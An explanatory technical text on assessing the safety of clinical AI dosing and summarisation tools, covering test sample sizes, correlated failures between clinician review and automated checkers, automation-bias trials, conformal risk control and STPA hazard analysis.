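Judging all 30,000 cases at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours. Reviewers also miss some dangerous suggestions. If they recognise only 80% of them, the hospital needs about 37,500 cases to support the same claim.

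The result also does not hold for every group of patients. If 5% of the 30,000 cases are kidney patients, the test includes 1,500 of them, and 1,500 cases without an error rule out only error rates above 1 in 500. To show that the error rate for kidney patients is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 error-free cases from kidney patients alone.

### Repeated runs are worth less than new patients

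A hospital that has only 1,000 suitable records might run each of them 30 times. This also produces 30,000 outputs, but they are not independent, because a patient whose record misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. The within-patient correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one run says nothing about the next for the same patient and 1 if all runs for a patient are right or wrong together. For *N* patients with *m* runs each, the effective sample size is

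*n*(eff) = *N* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 outputs are equivalent to 30,000/15.5, or about 1,900, independent cases. If none of the outputs contains an error, the hospital can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 650. Repeating each case more times would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed *N*/ρ, which is 2,000 here. A deterministic tool has a correlation of 1, so its 30,000 outputs would be equivalent to 1,000 independent cases.

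This formula describes the precision of an average and is only approximate for a test without errors. A simple case suggests that it is about right. Suppose the model is always correct for most patients and wrong half the time for a vulnerable few, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Thirty runs per patient would almost certainly expose any vulnerable patient, so a test of 1,000 patients without an error rules out a vulnerable share above about 1 in 330. Since the model errs on half of these patients' runs, the overall error rate is below about 1 in 670. If the error probabilities instead follow a smoother pattern, a beta distribution with the same correlation, the test is worth about 4,000 cases, still far fewer than 30,000.

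The correlation for a particular tool has to be estimated from repeated runs. For a yes-or-no output, it is roughly the chance that a "yes" recurs plus the chance that a "no" recurs, minus 1. The NHS figures give 0.964 + 0.629 − 1, or about 0.6. The correlation between errors could differ from this correlation between flags, but 0.5 is at least plausible.

A hospital that can carry out 30,000 reviews but cannot include 30,000 patients should therefore spread the reviews over as many patients as it can. With 15,000 patients and two runs each, the effective sample size is 20,000. Routine use also produces dependent cases. If every patient comes once a month, the tool's 20,000 suggestions a year concern only about 1,700 people.

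### Very low failure rates

For some systems, even 1 in 10,000 is far too often. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They show how little a successful test proves at that level. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

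*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without one. Someone who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have already believed that figure before the test began.

Butler and Finelli worked out how long such a test would take. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

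Clinical advice is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because a hospital could generate several years' worth of dose suggestions in a day or so. Butler and Finelli found that the test time shrinks if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run it much faster. In their most favourable example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 16 days of testing. But a clinician must also decide whether each dose suggestion is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

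Correcting errors as they appear does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give the test record of a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. A correction can also introduce a new fault. This risk is larger for a learned model, because retraining it to fix one kind of mistake can change its answers for any patient. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability expires when the model, its reference documents or its tools change. By that standard, an update from the vendor could invalidate the evidence from all 30,000 of the hospital's test cases.

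### Assuming that the software will fail

Medical device makers can assign a safety class to their software without estimating how likely it is to fail. Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, they must instead assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. The class then depends on how serious the resulting harm could be and on what protection exists outside the software.

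Applied to the anticoagulant tree, this convention treats all 20,000 suggestions a year as dangerous. If clinicians caught 80% of them, 4,000 would reach patients. That figure is useful for design, though not as a forecast. Even if clinicians caught 99.9%, 20 dangerous doses a year would get through, so review alone is not enough. The hospital would also need ways to limit the harm, such as a fixed cap on how far one suggestion can change a dose, or a blood test within a week of every change.

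The convention guards against figures like AECL's 10⁻¹¹, but it treats good and bad software alike. A hospital could not use it to choose between a tool that errs once in 500 suggestions and one that errs once in 5,000, although a sample of a few thousand cases could distinguish them. It seems sensible to assume a probability of 1 when deciding which safeguards to build, and to use a measured rate, with its upper limit, when estimating how many patients will be hurt.

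Other industries differ on which software errors to assign a probability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree for an aircraft alert that depends on a learned model to detect a sign. In line with recommended aviation practice, the tree leaves out logic errors in conventional software, which the industry tries to control through strict development rules. It includes insufficient performance of the learned model and assigns it a probability. The difference makes sense because developers expect a learned model to be wrong some of the time and can measure how often.

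### What Bayesian networks add

In a standard fault tree, an event either happens or does not, and a gate's inputs fully determine its output. A Bayesian network is also a diagram of events joined by arrows, but each event has a table with its probability for every combination of the events that influence it. An AND gate is the special case in which that probability is 1 if all the inputs have occurred and 0 otherwise. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) describes Bayesian networks as a generalisation of fault trees.

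The tables let an analyst include the case mix in the diagram. Suppose the tool errs in 1 of 50 suggestions for kidney patients and 1 of 950 for everyone else. With 1,000 kidney patients among the 20,000 cases, each group accounts for 20 of the 40 dangerous suggestions. If the number of kidney patients doubles while the total stays the same, the analyst changes one entry, the share of kidney patients, and the network gives 59 dangerous suggestions. With the fault tree, someone would have to notice that the probabilities of A and B were out of date and recalculate them.

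A network can also reason backwards from an observed event to its likely causes. Of the 40 dangerous suggestions, 10 came from wrong inputs, so when one is discovered, the chance that the inputs were to blame is 25%. Suppose that the dose would have been right for the patient's previous INR, and that this is true of 90% of the errors due to wrong inputs but only 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the inputs were to blame rises to

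(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75.

An engineer would then have good reason to check the link to the laboratory before testing the model.

Standard fault trees and simple Bayesian networks don't represent the order of events, which matters when a blood test may reveal an overdose before or after the bleed. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes dynamic fault trees, which add gates for this purpose, such as a priority-AND gate that triggers only if its inputs occur in a set order. An analyst can get a similar effect in a Bayesian network by giving each event a separate node for each day or week.

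Each yes-or-no influence doubles the number of probabilities in an event's table, and each probability must be estimated from data. Five influences, such as kidney disease, old age, a new drug, a missing test and a recent software update, require 32 probabilities. If the hospital divided its 30,000 test cases evenly among them, each estimate would rest on fewer than 1,000 cases. Even if none of those cases produced an error, the hospital could rule out only error rates above about 1 in 300.

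## Whether clinician review and automated checks fail independently

The fault tree for the anticoagulant tool multiplied the rate of dangerous suggestions by 0.2, the chance that a clinician approves one. The same AND gate underlies a common argument for using imperfect AI in clinics. A patient is harmed only if the tool is wrong and the clinician misses the error, so a good check can make up for a weak model.

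In their 2022 paper on quality management, Mercolli and colleagues regarded an AND gate as a safety feature. They reasoned that a clinic could in principle direct all its quality measures at the physicians' decision and would then not need to know how robust the model is, which is convenient because vendors disclose little about it. But they cautioned that this single barrier may not be enough when the risk is high.

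The logic is sound, but clinicians have to be good at catching this tool's errors in particular, and stay good at it after months of use.

### The chance of missing this particular error

The probability that an error occurs and also gets past the clinician is

*P*(error and miss) = *P*(error) × *P*(miss | error),

where the bar means "given". The last term is the chance of missing this error, from this tool, on this screen. A fault tree that uses a general figure for how often clinicians miss errors assumes that the two are equal.

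Suppose that 10 of the 40 dangerous suggestions are obvious, such as a tenfold overdose, and that clinicians catch 80% of those. The other 30 are plausible, such as 40 milligrams a week for a patient who needs 30, and clinicians catch only 30% of them. (This split is by how an error looks, not by its cause.) The number that reaches patients each year is

10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.7 = 2 + 21 = 23,

instead of the 8 in the fault tree. A hospital could easily make this mistake if it measured the 80% in a test that used only gross errors.

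The example also shows why a better tool may help less than expected. If the vendor eliminates all 10 obvious errors, the tool makes 25% fewer dangerous suggestions, but the number reaching patients falls only from 23 to 21. Clinicians now catch 30% of the errors instead of 42.5%, although they review as well as before.

Errors and misses can go together even if the clinician never sees the tool's answer, because some patients are hard for both. Suppose that 18,000 of the year's suggestions concern straightforward patients and 2,000 concern complicated ones. The tool makes 18 dangerous suggestions in the first group and 22 in the second. Clinicians miss 10% of errors in straightforward patients and 60% in complicated ones, which averages 15% over all 20,000 suggestions. Multiplying 40 by 0.15 gives 6 missed errors, but the true figure is 18 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.6 = 15. In general, if *p* is the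 tool's error rate for a given patient and *m* the clinician's miss rate for the same patient, then

average of *p* × *m* = (average *p*) × (average *m*) + covariance of *p* and *m*.

Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out their covariance, which is positive when the same patients are hard for both the clinician and the automated check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this overlap determines whether a language model is useful as a second reader. It adds that guidance for clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether the oversight works.

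### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for one reason, such as a flood that stops two backup pumps. A clinician and an AI tool can also fail for the same reason. If the record doesn't mention the aspirin that a patient bought at a supermarket, neither can take it into account.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the effect. Suppose that each of two similar safeguards fails with probability *q*, and that a share β of those failures has a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then approximately

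β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands. With a β of 0.1, both will fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Almost all of this comes from the first term, so making each pump slightly better would hardly help unless the shared causes also became rarer.

The effect is smaller for weak safeguards, but it still matters. Suppose two clinicians review each suggestion and each misses 20% of the 40 dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, both will miss an average of 1.6. With a β of 0.1 the figure is 2.1, and with a β of 0.5 it is 4.4. If β is 1, the second clinician catches none of the 8 that the first misses.

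For pumps, engineers can estimate β from records of past failures. A hospital has no such records for a clinician paired with a language model, and the two are not similar safeguards, so any β it uses is a guess. It can still calculate limits on how many errors both will miss. If one check misses a share *a* of errors and another misses a share *b*, the share that both miss cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*, and it cannot be less than *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative. Two checks that each miss 20% could together miss anything from none to 20%. A hospital that knows nothing about the overlap should therefore assume that the two checks together catch no more errors than the better one does alone.

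The beta factor and these limits only partly describe the relation between a clinician and a tool. The pumps do not influence each other, but the clinician usually reads the tool's suggestion before deciding, which can influence the decision.

### Clinicians faced with wrong output

The catch rates of 80% and 30% in the example are invented, but a recent trial found a similar contrast. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge papers prepared by staff from either standard templates or a language model's draft. The analysis included 117 cases, 58 of them with a draft. Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%).

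With 22 errors of each kind, the 95% intervals are wide but do not overlap, at about 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. An added claim is conspicuous to a doctor who has just seen the child, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation fits the sentence and looks like something a colleague might have written. The same kind of error occurred in the Kenyan clinics, where Agweyu and colleagues found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 outputs. Of those 50, 14 involved a misidentified drug or a misread acronym.

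The paediatric trial's reviewers rated none of the 117 final records as seriously wrong. This is reassuring about this department, but finding no serious errors in the 58 drafted records is compatible with a serious error rate of up to 5%. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that checked only whether clinicians edited the drafts would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully.

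Clinicians may make fewer edits even when a summary contains more errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports on a pilot with 100 hospital admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who read them afterwards found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

In a simulation with fictitious patient messages, primary care physicians also missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed draft replies on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the physicians in the same study sent at least one reply that contained an error.

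None of these studies shows whether the drafts made the physicians worse at noticing errors or whether the errors were just hard to notice. Telling these apart requires a comparison in which only the advice changes. Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

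| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the chance of a wrong rating was 0.8 for the inexperienced group and still 0.55 for the most experienced group. An analyst who saw only the middle column might instead enter a miss rate of 0.2 in a fault tree for any of the three groups.

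Training physicians to use AI does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others (adjusted difference 14.0 percentage points, 95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

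These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the affected group were sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases (90.5%), they scored only about 62% on the three corrupted ones, which gives their overall average of 76.1%.

But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of automation bias from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports another simulation in which wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their baseline. The review also cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that showing the machine's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

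A study cited in *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, provides contrary evidence. In that study, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words often produce nonsense, and the reviewer may remember what was said, so these errors are probably closer to obvious errors than to plausible ones.

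The size of the effect in daily practice is uncertain. In the experiments, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that tested it, while the anticoagulant tool makes two dangerous suggestions in 1,000. Clinicians who so rarely see a dangerous suggestion have little reason to examine each one closely, so they could be less attentive than in an experiment. But they might be more careful with real patients. A hospital should not adopt a miss rate from any of these studies, but it has good reason to expect a higher rate than a test of unaided clinicians would suggest.

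### Asking the same model again

Since clinicians miss so many errors, hospitals may want software to check the output first. The simplest check sends the request to the model several times and alerts the clinician if the answers differ, so it catches only errors that do not recur.

In the earlier determinism example, 100 requests each had a 10% chance of a dangerous dose and 50 each had a 60% chance, producing 10 + 30 = 40 dangerous suggestions a year. If each run is an independent draw, repeating each request once exposes 9 of the 10 dangerous suggestions in the first group but only 12 of the 30 in the second. The other 19 appear again in the repeat, so they raise no alert. With four repeats, about four dangerous suggestions still get through, nearly all from the second group.

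That is the favourable case, because if the 30 errors come instead from 30 requests that the model gets wrong every time, no number of repeats will expose any of them. An outdated INR in the input causes this kind of error, and so does a rule that the model consistently misapplies.

Repeating each request also raises alerts about harmless differences. Xiao and colleagues found ChatGPT-5.5 consistent on 94% of questions in their test. If the anticoagulant tool were equally consistent, repeating each request once would produce about 1,200 disagreements a year, or 30 for every dangerous suggestion. The check would need a narrower criterion, such as alerting only when the weekly doses differ by more than 10%.

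### Asking a different model

A different model, or a fixed set of rules, may catch errors that the first model repeats. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested both on records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks, in which the researchers had planted faults such as a skipped laboratory check. A rule-based checker found 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models found 87%, and the two together found 97% (95% interval 95% to 98%).

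The rules missed 29% of the faults and the language models missed 13%. If they failed independently, 3.8% of the faults (0.29 × 0.13) would get past both, which is close to the actual 3%. Rules and language models work so differently that they may share few weaknesses. But these were planted faults of known types, and a rule can catch a skipped test only if somebody thought to write that rule.

The study also shows that a check can catch most errors overall yet miss every error of one type. The benchmark's own grader, which compared results with reference answers, found 91% of the planted faults, more than either of the others, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The same weakness appeared in ordinary runs without planted faults. Among 587 of these that the grader had accepted, the rules flagged nine in which the agent was right to place no order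 but had never looked up the result that justified that decision.

Two language models probably have more in common than a language model and a set of rules, because they learned from much of the same text and, as checkers, usually read the same record. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which the failures of agents built on the same model were so strongly correlated that multiplying their separate reliabilities gave invalid results. They recommend independent verification and preserving dissent when several agents combine their answers. A model from another developer should help, but it can't correct an error that both models learned from the same textbooks, or an outdated INR that both received.

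Language models and clinicians may both be poor at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the best configurations of a model acting as judge found only 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions in clinical notes. It cites a study in which physicians also caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. If clinician review and the automated check each miss 70% of omissions, the limits given earlier imply that between 40% and 70% get past both. Of the roughly 20 missing warnings a year estimated in the anticoagulant worksheet, that would be 8 to 14.

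Models have done better on omissions in radiology reports, where a missing word can leave a visible gap in the text. Shen and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, used as a proofreader, detected all the critical omissions in one test set, while two groups of residents detected 25% and 50%. On real reports, 117 of its flags (56.5%) were correct, which implies about 90 false alarms.

A second opinion from software can also change how clinicians review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different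 families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit may be smaller in practice. The researchers had written the errors into the recommendations, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, the other models might make it too, and the physician would then see a green light. The trial also doesn't show whether the benefit came from the benchmark figure or the traffic light.

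An automated checker's performance is hard to measure because the clinicians it is normally judged against also miss errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the extra findings could be false alarms, and the vendor had an interest in the result. But if most are real, a hospital that calibrates its checker against clinicians' judgments will count many correct flags as mistakes.

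### Checking quotations against the record

Some tools support each statement with a quotation. An ordinary program can check that the quoted words occur in the source without relying on another language model. The check gives the same result every time and reliably detects invented quotations.

An automated check that a quotation appears in the source does not establish that the quotation supports the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of four clinical guidelines, and asked for a word-for-word quotation after every claim. A program compared the quotations with the guidelines, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the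 quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The highest rate of full support was 78.3%, for GPT-5 mini.

Most of the shortfall came from incomplete quotations rather than baseless claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A clinician could therefore have confirmed most of the claims, but would have had to search the guidelines to do so. The quotations on the screen were supposed to make that search unnecessary.

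Even a complete quotation can lead to a wrong dose. If the tool quotes last month's INR of 1.6 when a newer result is 3.4, the check still passes because the quoted words are in the record. In the NHS study, both ramipril prescriptions were real and quotable, but the model wrongly treated one as a duplicate. A tool can also quote one passage correctly and ignore another that contradicts it, or omit a warning, which leaves no statement to check. Comparing the tool's words with the record cannot find these errors, or errors made before the information was recorded. Patient records are also messier than the guidelines in this test, with copied notes and conflicting entries, so full support may be harder to achieve.

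### Setting a limit on missed errors

Most automated checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which an output is flagged. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing that threshold so that the rate of missed errors stays below a stated limit. *CARE* (June 2026) applies it to medical summaries.

The method starts with past summaries in which every sentence is already labelled as supported by the source or not. In CARE, the labels come from GPT-5. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then rates each sentence five times as "supported" (1), "partial" (0.5) or "unsupported" (0), and the average is the sentence's score. The software flags every sentence with a score at or below a threshold λ.

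For each possible λ, the software counts the documents in which at least one hallucinated sentence escaped the flag. If there are *k* such documents among *n*, it chooses the lowest λ, and so the fewest flags, for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen document as a failure to be on the safe side. With 350 documents and a limit of 15%, *k* can be at most 51. If the next document comes from the same population, the chance that it contains an unflagged hallucination is then no more than 15%.

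Detecting omissions requires two scores, one for how important a source sentence is and one for whether the summary covers it. CARE sets the thresholds for both scores together and limits the average share of a document's omissions that go unflagged. Setting them separately can push that average above the limit. When the researchers fixed the importance threshold and then added an arbitrary coverage threshold, the average rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset.

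With both thresholds set together, CARE stayed within its 15% limit on all five datasets. For hallucinations, it flagged 8% to 24% of the summary sentences and missed at least one hallucination in 5.7% to 12.8% of documents. Finding omissions required far more reading. For hospital discharge summaries, CARE marked an average of 236 source sentences per document, about two thirds of the source, so a clinician may as well read the whole record.

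The guarantee is useful because it replaces an arbitrary threshold with a stated limit, but it is an average over all documents. Suppose 5% of a hospital's documents concern kidney patients and every one contains a missed error. The hospital can still meet a 15% limit if no more than about 10% of its other documents contain one.

The limit must also account for how often errors occur. Only one in 500 of the anticoagulant tool's suggestions is dangerous, so a checker that never raised a flag would easily meet a 15% limit. To let through no more than 8 dangerous suggestions a year, the hospital would have to set α at 8/20,000, or 0.0004. The formula then requires at least 2,499 labelled suggestions, with no missed error among them. A sample of that size would contain about five dangerous suggestions, which would determine the threshold.

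CARE limits only the errors that the labelling model recognises. Its mathematics cannot correct for errors that the model overlooks, because they are not counted. In tests that added mistakes to the labels, the limit held on one dataset even when the labels missed up to 20% of the hallucinations. But when the mistakes matched those of the scoring model, the rate of missed errors rose to 16–17% on two datasets and 27% on the discharge summaries, almost twice the limit. This common-cause failure is plausible in practice because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to the same family, and asking GPT-5-mini five times does not protect against it.

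Clinicians could provide the labels instead. Two of them labelled 46 documents, and CARE's existing thresholds caught 88% of the hallucinated sentences they identified. In one set of 15 short notes, CARE missed an average of 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The sample is small, but it suggests that whether the system meets its limit can depend on who decides what was important enough to include.

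In a small experiment, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with flags from CARE. Without CARE, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, they highlighted 60.3% themselves, an increase that could be due to chance, and the flags alone covered 56.7%. If clinicians and CARE missed omissions independently, 83% would have been highlighted, flagged or both, and the actual figure was 79.0%. The clinicians and the flags therefore complemented each other fairly well, at least for omissions that GPT-5 could recognise, and reviews with CARE took no longer. However, no clinician scored the edited summaries, so it is unclear how many flagged omissions were repaired.

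### Measuring the overlap

A hospital can measure whether two checks fail together by giving both the same set of known errors. Suppose it collects 200 dangerous suggestions, of which clinicians miss 100 and a second model misses 60. If the checks were independent, about 30 errors (200 × 0.5 × 0.3) would get past both. If 50 do, the combined miss rate is 25% instead of 15%. The hospital depends on clinicians to catch the 60 errors that the model misses, but they miss 50 of those, or 83%, compared with 50% of the full set.

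Clinicians should see the planted errors during ordinary work, mixed with many correct suggestions and without being told it is a test. Otherwise the hospital measures how well they search for errors rather than how well they normally review suggestions. Mercolli and colleagues propose a related test of the model, run regularly in-house with corrupted inputs and other deliberately difficult cases. The hospital could extend it to the whole path from patient record to approved order, using fictitious patients so that no planted dose reaches a real one.

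If the overlap is large, another check of the same kind will add little. A check that uses different information is more promising. A pharmacist who asks the patient about other medicines can discover the aspirin, and a comparison with the laboratory system can reveal an old INR. Clinicians could also write down a dose before they see the tool's suggestion, so that the suggestion can't influence their choice, but this would use up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

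The measured overlap will probably be too low, because an error that clinicians and software both miss is unlikely to enter the test set. In the anticoagulant clinic, some of these errors will be discovered only when the patient's next blood test shows that the dose was wrong.

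## STPA: unsafe decisions and missing feedback

A dosing tool and a second model can both miss that an INR is outdated because neither received the new result, and a clinician can miss it by assuming that the tool did. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for gaps of this kind. It is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. "Control" covers every decision that should keep a process safe, whether a doctor, a manager or a program makes it. Control is inadequate if a decision doesn't suit the circumstances, comes at the wrong time or never takes effect.

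Thomas and colleagues describe a rule at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that causes problems even when every component works correctly. The rule updates a patient's dosing weight, which determines drug doses, whenever staff record a new weight. This helps on hospital wards, where doctors often forget to enter the dosing weight. But cancer clinics need the dosing weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy, so a routine weighing elsewhere makes the treatment plan inaccurate, and staff have to review it by hand.

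Leveson, Thomas and colleagues distinguish safety from reliability in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* because computer systems can interact in a way that reliably keeps the pharmacist from learning of a patient's allergy. They also point out that most actions are dangerous only in context. For example, prescribing a drug becomes a hazard if the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that conflicts with it.

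### The steps, applied to the anticoagulant tool

The analyst first lists the losses, the outcomes that patients, staff and managers cannot accept. For the anticoagulant tool, the main loss is death or serious injury from a bleed or a clot. The analyst then lists the hazards, such as "a patient takes a dose that is wrong for their current INR", and inverts each one to get a constraint that the system must meet.

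The next step is the control structure, a diagram of who or what makes each decision and what information comes back. It leaves out most technical detail. For the anticoagulant tool, its contents might be:

| Controller | Decision | Feedback available | Feedback missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which dose to suggest | INR results and drug list in the record | Missed tablets, aspirin from a supermarket |
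| Clinician | Whether to approve the dose | The suggestion, the record, the next blood test | Whether the tool used the latest INR |
| Hospital IT team | When to repair the data link | Complaints from users | Wrong inputs that no user notices |
| Vendor | When to change the model | Its own tests | Bleeds and clots at this hospital |

Every controller acts on a picture of the process, which STPA calls a process model. For a person this is a belief, and for software it is a set of stored values. After the laboratory changes its code, the tool holds an INR of 1.6 for a patient whose INR is 3.4. The clinician believes the tool has the latest result, and the IT team believes the link works.

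The analyst then goes through every decision and asks how it could become an unsafe control action, an action or omission that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

- Not providing the action: the tool does not warn the clinician when a patient starts an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin.
- Providing it: the tool suggests a higher dose when the patient's current INR is above 3.
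- Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order: the clinician orders a blood test a month after a large dose change, when the patient needs one within a week.
- Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long: the clinic keeps a patient on a temporarily reduced dose after the antibiotic course has ended.

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a course of treatment. A dose suggestion happens at one moment, so the analyst leaves that type blank. Each entry includes a source, a type, an action and a context. The context matters most, because suggesting a higher dose is safe and useful for many patients.

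Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could arise. Thomas and colleagues sort them into four classes. The first is unsafe controller behaviour, as when the tool receives the right INR but still suggests too high a dose. The second is an unsafe feedback path, as when the tool still holds last month's INR because of the new laboratory code. The third is an unsafe control path, where a safe decision goes wrong on its way to the patient, for example because the pharmacy dispenses tablets of the wrong strength. The fourth is unsafe behaviour of the controlled process, as when the patient receives the right tablets but takes them twice a day instead of once.

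The scenarios lead to safety requirements. To deal with the outdated INR, the hospital could require the tool to show the date of the result it used and to withhold a suggestion if that result is too old.

### A silent error as a missing feedback path

For the fault tree, the analyst needed the probability of wrong inputs (0.0005 per suggestion). For STPA, the analyst asks who would find out about wrong inputs, from what information, and how soon. The unsafe control action is that the IT team does not repair the data link while the tool is receiving outdated results. In the scenario that leads to it, the suggestions look ordinary, so no user complains and the team never hears of the problem.

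An analyst can record this gap without knowing how often laboratory codes change. The remedy is to add the missing feedback path, such as a daily comparison of the two systems that alerts a named person.

Errors that don't recur expose other gaps in information. One occurs when the vendor changes the model without telling the hospital. Another occurs when the hospital doesn't save the exact inputs and output, so an engineer investigating a complaint a week later has no feedback about the original event.

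The approach is weaker when the inputs are right and the model still suggests a dangerous dose, as in 30 of the 40 dangerous suggestions in the fault-tree example. The hospital's computers don't hold the correct dose at that moment, so they have no signal to send. The analyst can add a second opinion, or feedback after the decision, such as a blood test done sooner than usual or statistical monitoring of outcomes.

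### Decision support at Veterans Affairs

In September 2025, Thomas and colleagues published an STPA of the rule-based decision support in the VA's Oracle record system. The VA runs 170 inpatient and more than 1,300 outpatient facilities. The researchers had to finish within the contract period, so they concentrated on the clinicians, the software, the IT team that maintains the rules, and the clinical councils, which are groups of specialists who review requests for new rules. The wider control structure includes the vendor, regulators and insurers, but the researchers did not analyse their decisions in detail.

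In this structure, a clinician asks for a rule and a council decides whether it is useful. The IT team decides whether the rule is feasible and writes it. The software then shows alerts to clinicians, who treat the patients. Information about how a rule performs has to travel back up the same chain.

The researchers list about 120 unsafe control actions and caution that there may be more. Roughly half are actions by the IT team, and only a quarter are by the software. In one, the IT team leaves a broken rule unfixed because nobody has reported it. In another, a clinician types a drug into a free-text note, where the rules cannot detect it, and gets no warning that this will prevent an interaction alert.

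In a third scenario, the server is overloaded, but the software receives no information about the overload. It may skip a rule check and display nothing. The same order would probably trigger the alert when the server is less busy. Even a fixed rule can therefore produce a silent, non-reproducible error.

The main findings concern how the rules are maintained and monitored. Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules. Reviewing each rule for half an hour a year would take 2,000 hours, about one person's full working year. The team learns of a broken rule mainly when a clinician chooses to report it, and no group is responsible for monitoring how the rules perform.

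Some of the necessary data exist, but detailed logs last only 30 days, so the team would struggle to see a decline as slow as that of Boston's amiodarone alert. Other data need cleaning before use. For instance, the reported rate at which clinicians override alerts, about 90%, includes notices whose only button is "OK".

About a third of the rules come from the vendor, which does not reliably announce new versions, so some of the VA's copies are several versions behind. The VA carefully records why it approves each rule, but nothing links those records to the rule once it is in use.

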